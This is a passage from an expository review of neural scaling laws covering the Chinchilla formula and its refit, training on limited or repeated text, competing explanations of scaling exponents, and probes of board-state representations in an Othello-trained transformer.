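Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the teams counted parameters. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their count, which makes small models look much smaller than they are. One of their smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 6.8 million with them. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion without and 1.6 billion with. Between these two networks, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without embeddings but only about 230-fold with them, so leaving them out makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with computation.

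*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced both results with the same set of two-layer transformers. When embedding parameters were left out of the count, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. When they were counted, the best model size and amount of data grew at almost the same rate.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead explains the gap by saying that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early training and so favoured large models trained briefly. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the gap without changing the training schedule, though they think such details may matter more in deeper networks.

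### The formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where L is the test loss.

- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from having read only D tokens.

The original constants fitted the data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which that team confirmed, and that the original paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The faulty fit implied that the best training would use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches the ratio used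 for Chinchilla. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, with the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The table applies them to Chinchilla, to a model of Gopher's size trained with the same amount of computation, and to the 8-billion-parameter model from the storage-capacity calculation. Rounding affects the last digit.

| Parameters | Tokens | E | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Total |
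|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |

At Chinchilla's size, adding 1 per cent to either the parameters or the tokens lowers the loss by about 0.00028 nats, so trading one for the other would not help. For the 280-billion-parameter model, 1 per cent more data lowers the loss by 0.00046 nats and 1 per cent more parameters by only 0.00018, so a smaller model trained on more text would do better. The 8-billion-parameter model uses about a fifth more computation than Chinchilla and still has a higher loss. Developers accept the higher loss because a small model is cheaper to run.

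Returns diminish quickly as models and datasets grow. Halving the part of the loss due to limited parameters takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the part due to limited data takes about 6.7 times as much text. Doing both takes nearly 50 times the computation and would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.08 nats per token.

### How far to trust the formula

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the formula has no theoretical basis and often fits poorly. When they applied general-purpose regression methods to the results that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, the error on held-out results fell by nearly half. Fitting a separate curve for each model size cut the fitting error to about a sixth, but required many more adjustable constants. The exponent for data in these curves ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula uses 0.37 for every model size.

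Despite this criticism, the formula is still useful for deciding how to divide computation between model size and data. It implies that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.51, and Barkeshli and colleagues' preferred method gives an exponent of 0.48.

The estimate of E, which was 1.69 in the original fit, needs more caution because it is an extrapolation to infinite scale. E includes any loss that the network's design makes unavoidable, as well as the randomness of the text. Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer transformers had a context of only 100 tokens, and fitting the same formula to them gave an E of 2.80. Different text and tokens may account for part of the difference from 1.82, but a network with so short a context cannot use a name that appeared 200 tokens earlier, and the resulting errors are included in E.

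Leaving out E distorts the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues found that, for one family of models, omitting E changed the exponent for parameters by nearly a factor of two. This may partly explain why Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no such term, reported an exponent of only 0.076. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) adds that the exponents are not universal constants and can change with how researchers prepare the data.

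### What a falling loss establishes

A steady fall in test loss shows that models get better at predicting text like their training text. This is strong evidence on the prediction test over a very wide range of scales, but it does not show which regularities the models learned. A model could lower its loss by finding a general rule or by adding special cases, as the widening table of contexts does for the even process. Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws in transformers trained on random walks through random graphs, which have no grammar or meaning to learn.

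A model's loss is not enough to tell which abilities it has. The formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.02 nats between Chinchilla and a model of Gopher's size trained with the same computation. But Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore consider the regular fall in loss uninteresting in itself. They object to the strong scaling hypothesis partly because emergent abilities are commonly defined as ones that appear suddenly and unpredictably. They also doubt that existing tests measure cognitive abilities at all, because we have no good theory of what abilities an AI model has or how they develop.

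Some sudden gains in ability may come from how answers are scored. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite 2023 work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who made apparent jumps in arithmetic disappear by changing the measure. Steady improvement on individual tokens looks abrupt when an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, a model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time, rising to 35 per cent at 90 per cent token accuracy and 90 per cent at 99 per cent.

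This point also lets defenders reply that they can forecast any ability that improves smoothly under a suitable measure, and that the forecast can fail. Chinchilla tested such a forecast, since Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best model size before training the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) chose their training methods by test loss alone and only afterwards gave the models three question-answering tests, on which models with lower loss made fewer errors.

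These forecasts covered only general improvement, whereas Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for predictions that a particular ability will appear at a particular size.

### What has to hold for scaling to work

Scaling curves describe well-tuned models, because researchers usually try many training settings for each combination of parameters and data and record the lowest loss. Lavie and colleagues explain that if engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a larger one using standard software defaults, the larger network may do no better. Newer rules adjust the starting weights and step sizes as a network gets wider, so that the signals in each layer stay about the same size. With these rules, wider networks consistently perform better.

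Depth causes a similar problem. Training adjusts the early layers with a signal that passes backwards through all the later ones. If each of 100 layers weakens this signal by 10 per cent, less than one part in 30,000 reaches the first layer, so that layer barely learns. Modern networks avoid this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so give the signal a path around the layer.

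The model must also be able to express the regularities in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that a table of how often each token follows each other token stops improving at a loss of about 5.4 nats on web text, however much text is used to build it. The loss of their two-layer transformers was approaching about 2.8 nats on the same kind of text. A model's size also limits how far its error can fall. In Hestness and colleagues' translation experiments, networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters each approached a fixed error as the dataset grew, while networks that were made larger as the data grew continued to improve.

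Finally, the data must contain regularities that a model can keep finding as it grows. A network that has learned modular addition has nothing more to gain from scale, while one trained on random labels has nothing general to learn. Web text has common patterns, such as spelling, and a very long tail of rarer ones. But a model learns the patterns in its training text, which may not be the ones its developers want it to learn. Proofs are rare on the web, so a model can reduce its average loss a great deal without getting much better at mathematics. Developers can often improve a skill more cheaply by adding text that uses it than by enlarging the model.

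### When the text runs out

The formula assumes that every token is new. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation used to train language models grows fourfold each year. If model size and training data grow by the same factor, four times the computation requires twice as much text. After five years, training would need 32 times as much text, but the supply would have grown by only 16 per cent. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) assumes that human-written text typically covers about a tenth of what the largest models would ideally use.

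One remedy is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the test loss rise, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with that change larger models always did better, much as the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test error in linear regression.

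They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. By fitting curves to the results, they estimated the lowest loss each approach could reach:

| Approach, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
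| Unlimited number of models, each with unlimited parameters | 3.17 |

The usual approach would need about 5.2 times as much text to match the last figure. The best ensemble actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual approach would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Most of the gain does not require a large final model, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

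In the same study, Kim and colleagues' curves level off at about 1.9 nats with unlimited text, far below the 3.17 nats for an unlimited number of infinitely large models trained on limited text. Even those models would therefore miss most of the structure that more text would reveal.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits poorly when models reread the same text. In the formula, the loss from limited data does not depend on model size, but in their experiments, with 100 million to 400 million tokens, having less text raised the loss more for large models than for small ones. A formula in which model size and data interact fitted much better. They also reduced the loss by training models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their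 theoretical explanation is that hiding tokens makes it harder for a model to rely on details specific to one passage.

Later work has raised the number of useful passes well above four. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained on a billion tokens and updated the model after smaller batches of text than usual. The extra randomness in the updates seems to reduce overfitting. Joining the documents in new combinations on each pass also helped. With these and other changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes and a 153-million-parameter model for 240. But small batches make training slow, because each update must wait for the previous one. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years to reach its best loss this way.

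In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens and saved 128 versions during training, most of which learned partly from the predictions of the version before. A weighted average of the versions' predictions performed as well as a standard model would with about 12 times as much text, and a longer run raised this to 12.9 times. An ordinary ensemble had already reached about 10 times.

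Gains of this size would make up for most or all of a tenfold shortage. However, the experiments used at most 3 billion tokens, about one five-thousandth of the 15 trillion that some models train on. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that the advantage persists with more text, but their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens.

### What the abilities of current systems add

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The proof of an open problem can hardly have been copied from the training data, so these systems pass the use test in mathematics. Open problems also meet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's demand for clear tests, because anyone can name the problem in advance and a computer can often check the answer. But the proofs are much weaker evidence that predicting text at scale is enough. After learning to predict text, the systems go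 through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as reaching an answer that a program accepts as correct. They also make many attempts and use tools such as proof checkers. A model that finds a valid argument once in a thousand tries can still solve a problem if a checker rejects the invalid ones. To measure how much scale contributes, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning, tools and number of attempts. Even then, a correct proof would not show how the model represents the mathematics it uses.

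## What sets the rate of improvement: text statistics and random graphs

The exponent of a scaling law determines how quickly the excess loss (the loss above the irreducible level) falls as the text or the model grows. Researchers have derived power laws from very different assumptions, some of which require almost no structure in the data. The structure of language therefore may not determine the exponent, in which case the steady fall in loss would be weaker evidence that models learn that structure.

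### Surfaces, spectra and skills

In one geometric explanation, the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface within a much larger space, and a model divides this surface into small regions and approximates the true function separately in each. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) points out that halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times as many parameters or examples. This is the curse of dimensionality again, but it depends on the dimension of the surface rather than the number of inputs.

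Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predict an exponent of about 4/d. The 4 makes sense if the model fits a flat piece in each region. A flat piece misses a curved function by an amount proportional to the square of the region's width, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. With N regions, the width is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d).

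Bahri and colleagues found that this relation held when the data came from another network with a known number of inputs, but that it was much less clear for standard image datasets. The relation is hard to test for language. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 would imply a surface of about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would imply 11 or 12. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of separate tokens don't lie on any obvious surface.

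A different explanation starts from the spectrum of the data, which is the list of variances along uncorrelated directions, sorted from largest to smallest. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) analysed linear regression on fixed random features. Suppose the j-th variance is proportional to j^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first k directions misses the rest, whose variances add up to roughly k^(−α)/α. With N parameters and D examples, it can learn at most about min(N, D) directions, so the loss falls as a power of whichever is smaller. If α is 0.5, going from 100 directions to 10,000 cuts the loss to a tenth.

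In this model, the power law in the loss comes directly from the power law in the data. Maloney and colleagues found no scaling law in a linear model whose inputs all had the same variance. They also found that the loss levels off once the size of the model or the dataset exceeds the number of directions in the data.

But the spectrum alone does not always determine the exponent. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) considers features that are usually zero, like a rare medical term that appears in few documents but matters a great deal when it does. In one case, the j-th feature appears in only one in j² training examples, and the variances fall as j^(−3.3). A dataset of D examples then contains only about √D different features, and the loss falls as D^(−1.15). If every feature appeared in every example, the loss would fall as D^(−2.3), even though the variances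 and correlations would be the same.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a model learns separate skills and facts, starting with those it needs most often. If the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills has excess loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the parameter exponent is α. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is α/(α+1). Sous and Winer's formula reduces to this one when all features are equally large and differ only in how often they appear.

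Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each task suddenly, but they learned different tasks at different scales, so the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. Many abrupt gains in ability can therefore average out to a smooth scaling law.

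In real language models, unlike in these tasks, the loss on a typical token improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that predicting the token takes several skills. This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any curve for a single token is compatible with some combination of skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

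### Deriving the exponent from measurements of text

None of these explanations gives an exponent for language unless someone first finds the dimension of the surface, the right spectrum or the list of skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked from two quantities that they could measure. Their argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look:

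1. For each separation n, compare how often each pair of tokens occurs n tokens apart with how often it would do so by chance. The strength of the strongest such pattern falls as n^(−β).
2. An estimate of these frequencies from D tokens has a random error proportional to D^(−1/2).
3. A pattern is detectable only if it is stronger than this error, so n^(−β) must exceed a multiple of D^(−1/2). The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
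4. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).
5. Putting the longest usable context in place of n gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

For example, suppose two words each make up one token in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together at a given separation about once in a million positions. If they appear together 10 per cent more often than that, 100 million positions contain about 110 such pairs instead of 100. Chance alone makes this count vary by about 10, so the pattern is barely detectable. At a larger separation, where the excess is 5 per cent, detecting it takes four times as much text.

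The derivation also needs an assumption about the model. The excess loss comes partly from context too distant to use and partly from poor use of the nearer context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the second part falls at least as fast as the first. If it falls more slowly, as D^(−δ) with δ less than γ/(2β), the exponent is δ, and the statistics of the text no longer determine it.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for a table of contexts, which has to learn each long context separately, and also for shallow networks. To check it for a transformer, they looked at predictions from at most 12 previous tokens, using only datasets large enough for the model to have detected the correlations at those distances. The remaining excess loss fell faster than D^(−γ/(2β)) at every context length. So the transformer was learning to use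 nearby context quickly, which suggests it was sharing information between contexts rather than storing each one.

### How well the prediction works

Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each. The last two rows of the table give 95 per cent ranges for the exponents they fitted to the losses.

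| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in uncertainty with context length (γ) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Fall in correlation with distance (β) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Predicted range | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Fitted to the five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to all the datasets (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

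With ten times as much training text, the usable context should become about 3.7 times as long for TinyStories and 3.4 times as long for WikiText, and the loss should fall by about 35 and 28 per cent, respectively. The fitted ranges overlap the predicted ones, although the TinyStories exponent drifts downwards as larger datasets are included in the fit. Some drift is consistent with the theory, because the usable context eventually approaches the model's maximum context length.

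The theory also makes a prediction about whole families of curves, which is harder to match by luck than two exponents. For each context length n, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss on tokens with n predecessors against the amount of training text. The curves were far apart because longer contexts take more text to use and allow better predictions. The theory predicts that the curves will coincide after dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. With this rescaling, the curves nearly coincided for both collections.

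The main exception was a Llama-style transformer trained on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss was compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this.

The prediction also depends on neural networks more than the formula suggests. β can be measured by counting alone, but long contexts can't be counted reliably because most occur only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the models trained on the most text. They got consistent values from different transformers, a non-transformer network and the lookup method Infini-gram, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the losses had stabilized enough to use at only the first few context lengths.

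With the largest datasets, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Extrapolating that far is risky. For example, correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a separation of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first, so by their own formula the exponent should change once a model has enough text to use longer contexts.

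Even within this range, the formula may not be a limit for every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can do better than the theory implies because they apply the same rule at every position.

### Power laws from a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data that contain no power laws. They generated a graph of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges by connecting each pair of nodes with the same small probability. Each node has 13 neighbours on average. A random walk on this graph moves at each step to one of the current node's neighbours, all equally likely. Each node is a token, and the training data are the sequences of nodes that the walks visited.

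There is very little to learn from a random walk on this graph. The best possible predictor needs only a list of each node's neighbours, and earlier steps of the walk don't improve its predictions. The number of neighbours stays close to the average, with no long tail of rare, highly connected nodes. Correlations between steps decay exponentially rather than as a power law.

The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves had about 7 times the squared error of the power laws for parameters and 24 times for data. A smaller graph, with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried a graph in which the number of neighbours per node does follow a power law. The results were similar, though the power law for parameters fitted slightly less well.

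They compared the data exponent with the one that simple counting would give. If the true probability of a transition is p, the share of D samples in which it occurs has a variance of p(1 − p)/D. When the estimates are close to the true probabilities, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, so on average it falls as 1/D, which is an exponent of 1. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the excess loss of a large enough table of counts to 10 per cent of its earlier value, while the transformer's, with an exponent of 0.75, falls only to about 18 per cent.

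On this task, the exponent depends on the learner as well as the data. When two learners train on the same walks, the more flexible one, the transformer, improves more slowly. It has to learn that only the current node matters. It also trains on each walk only once, so more data means more training steps, and the effect of too few steps could be mistaken for the effect of too little data.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. The simplest version was a random walk in which each token's probability, taken from web text, depended only on the token before it. They also used text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally the web text itself. The table gives the results for two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens.

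| Training data | Estimated irreducible loss, in nats | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk based on pairs of adjacent tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The irreducible loss decreases down the table because context helps more with prediction in richer text. The parameter exponent also falls by half, so halving the excess loss takes about twice as many parameters for the simplest data and four times as many for real text. Almost all of this drop in the exponent happens between the first two rows, and by this measure a two-layer transformer's output is indistinguishable from web text. The data exponent changes much less.

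The training recipe can affect the exponents as much as the text does. Two-layer transformers trained on web text had a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51 when trained with a different rule for setting the starting weights and step sizes, larger batches and a context of 100 tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents depend on which points the fit includes, and that the random-graph results needed a careful search for good training settings. They suggest that the power law for parameters might vanish if one could find the best training method for every model size, since small models often fail because they are hard to train, not because they are too small to represent the answer.

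### Can both results be right?

The two studies are compatible. The random graph study shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data has none. The statistics of text may still determine the exponent when text limits the model, as Cagnetta and colleagues found on their two collections.

Their formula explains why the cases differ. On a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so more data can't make a longer context useful. All of the excess loss comes from imperfect use of the current node, and its exponent is the unknown δ, which the text statistics don't determine. The theory therefore neither predicts the exponent of 0.75 nor conflicts with it. But a power law by itself is not evidence that a model is learning to use longer contexts, because the transformers trained on random graphs produced one even though longer contexts couldn't help them.

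Liu and Gore (2026) disagree more directly in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed at about 1/3 for both data and parameters, and that the details of the text affect only the coefficients. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that uses exponentials to turn a network's scores into probabilities.

A network makes a confident prediction when its scores are far apart. Let s be the overall size of the scores. When s is large, the network's predictions are uncertain only for inputs whose two best options are nearly tied. The share of such inputs falls as 1/s, and so does the loss. The slope of 1/s is proportional to 1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s². As a result, s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as time^(−1/3). If a model trains on each token once, training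 time is roughly proportional to the amount of text.

This argument requires varied data with some near-ties, but no power law in the data. Transformers also use softmax in attention. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) found that late in training, some attention scores in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, kept growing at about the predicted rate, while the scores for the next token did not. They conclude that attention is probably the bottleneck.

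Liu and Gore left the time exponent free for four Pythia models and obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for data is also 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values from Cagnetta and colleagues, 0.14 to 0.19, describe early training, before predictions become sharply peaked.

The gap may also be partly due to differences in what the studies measured. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned their models so that only the amount of text limited them, whereas the softmax argument concerns the number of training steps. They also fitted plain power laws without a term for irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting this term can make an exponent much too small. The prediction can still match the experiment, because the omission affects γ and the fitted exponent in the same way, but it makes 0.185 and 0.37 not directly comparable.

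The small transformers' data exponents on web text, 0.41 and 0.51, also don't fit a fixed exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, so this is not decisive. A better test would be to train large models on several very different collections of text. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts exponents that vary with γ and β, while Liu and Gore predict the same exponent for every collection. If training steps are the real limit, as Liu and Gore suspect, developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing varied text instead of finding more.

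### The same curve with much less to learn

Suppose someone measured the spectrum of a natural dataset and drew random numbers from a multidimensional bell curve with that spectrum. The artificial data would have the same variances and correlations, but no objects, grammar or facts. In the model that Maloney and colleagues solved, the loss on such data falls along the familiar scaling curve, even though training never changes the features. Larger models would predict these numbers better without gaining any ability we would call intelligent.

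A similar result holds for a model of real text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a predictor that uses only the current token, which it represents by a fixed list of random numbers. The paper derives a formula for how the predictor's excess loss depends on the length of that list, the size of the vocabulary and the frequencies of the tokens. The formula closely matched experiments on two collections of text, and under the right conditions it has the same form as the scaling laws for large models. But because the predictor uses only the current token, it can't keep track of the subject of a sentence at any size.

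The theory of separate skills leads to the same conclusion. Michaud and colleagues count both facts and algorithms as things a model can learn. Their formula depends on how often the model needs each item, how much space the item takes up and how much learning it reduces the loss. A model that learned a million birthdays would have the same scaling curve as one that learned a million methods of reasoning if these three quantities were the same.

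Scaling is still interesting because web text contains ever rarer regularities for larger models to learn, partly because it has structure at every scale. A book has a theme, chapters, paragraphs and sentences, with something to predict at every level. On this view, scaling laws mainly reflect the data, and a good architecture and training method just do not hinder learning. This is a more careful version of Betker's claim that the dataset determines what a model becomes.

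A power law in the frequencies of events is not enough for this kind of continued learning. For example, a dataset could record tosses of many coins, some fair and others that land heads once in a thousand or once in a million tosses. It would contain events of every frequency, but a learner that had estimated each coin's bias would have nothing left to discover. Continued learning depends on whether rarer events keep revealing new regularities that help with prediction.

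The emphasis on data also explains why the choice of training examples can change how fast loss falls. Maloney and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which clever pruning of a dataset made loss fall exponentially, faster than the original power law.

But the exponents depend on the learner as well as the data. The transformers on the random graph improved more slowly than counting would, and two training recipes gave different exponents on the same web text. The steepness of a curve also doesn't identify the regularities behind it. An experimenter can check a model's predictions against the true neighbours of every node in the random graph, but web text has no comparable set of correct answers.

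## Sequence models of board games and city streets

Nobody has a list of the true states behind web text, but the states behind a board game are easy to work out because the moves determine where every piece stands. Researchers can therefore train a network only on lists of moves, without showing it the board, and check whether it tracks the board. They have done the same with routes through a city, where the hidden state is the current location.

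### From prediction to hidden state

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, define hidden states purely in terms of prediction. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if any given future is just as likely after one as after the other. For example, if Othello players choose moves by looking only at the board, two sequences of moves that reach the same position belong to the same causal state. For the even process, the causal states are the two states of the machine that generates it.

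The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. If two histories are in the same state, any sequence of future symbols has the same probability after one as after the other. This includes sequences that begin with a given next symbol, so when both histories are extended by that symbol, what follows still has the same probabilities, and the extended histories share a state too. A predictor can therefore track causal states one symbol at a time, without rereading the history. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that no smaller set of states predicts as well.

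A model that predicts the next symbol exactly can also predict any number of symbols exactly, as Shalizi stresses in his notebook on language models. The probability of the next two symbols is the probability of the first, given the current state, times the probability of the second, given the updated state. But an exact predictor doesn't have to represent the board. It could use the whole list of moves as its state, adding each new move to the list, and look up the probabilities in an enormous table. Only the smallest exact predictor has to treat all equivalent histories alike. A real network is much too small to hold such a table, but its predictions aren't exact either, and training isn't guaranteed to find the most compact solution.

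### What near-perfect prediction guarantees

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved a related result for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If, after every legal history, a model gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one, it also correctly separates legal longer sequences from illegal ones.

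They use a version of Connect Four to show how little this implies about a model that is only nearly right. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But all its moves are legal whenever no column is full, which is true of (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of states. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so testing only the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes them.

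Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a guarantee that allows for some error. They consider distinguishers, programs that read the start of a document and the next k tokens and output 0 or 1. A distinguisher's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for a model's continuations than for real ones. For example, a chess distinguisher could output 1 whenever a continuation contains an illegal move. Real games contain no illegal moves, so its advantage would be the share of the model's continuations that contain at least one.

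If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags improves the model. Cao and Vempala proved that this correction reduces the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that a slightly larger network can implement it. So if no slightly larger network lowers the loss by that much, no distinguisher has an advantage of α. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

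The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, measured over the whole distribution rather than a sample. Gradient descent may not achieve this. The theorem also covers only distinguishers of limited size. It applies to recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, whereas the experiments below used transformers. Most importantly, the starts of the documents come from the training distribution, so a model could play illegally in every position that real games almost never reach and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model represents internally.

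### Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal can depend on moves made much earlier in the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. It received each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about the rules or the shape of the board. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the first copy and 5.17 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained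 network.

The network had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on random games, leaving out one of the four possible opening moves and so a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes took the 512 numbers that the network computes at a given layer and predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A powerful probe might compute the board from the moves by itself, so they also tried probes on an untrained network, whose activity still carries information about the moves.

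A two-layer probe was wrong about at least 25 per cent of squares when applied to the untrained network, but only 1.7 per cent when applied to the best layer of the network trained on random games. For the championship network, the lowest error was 9.4 per cent. Linear probes, which can use only weighted sums of the 512 numbers, never had an error below 20 per cent.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The activity that represents a black disc therefore reverses with every move, so no single weighted sum can read it. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

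### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe detects, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity partway through the computation until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

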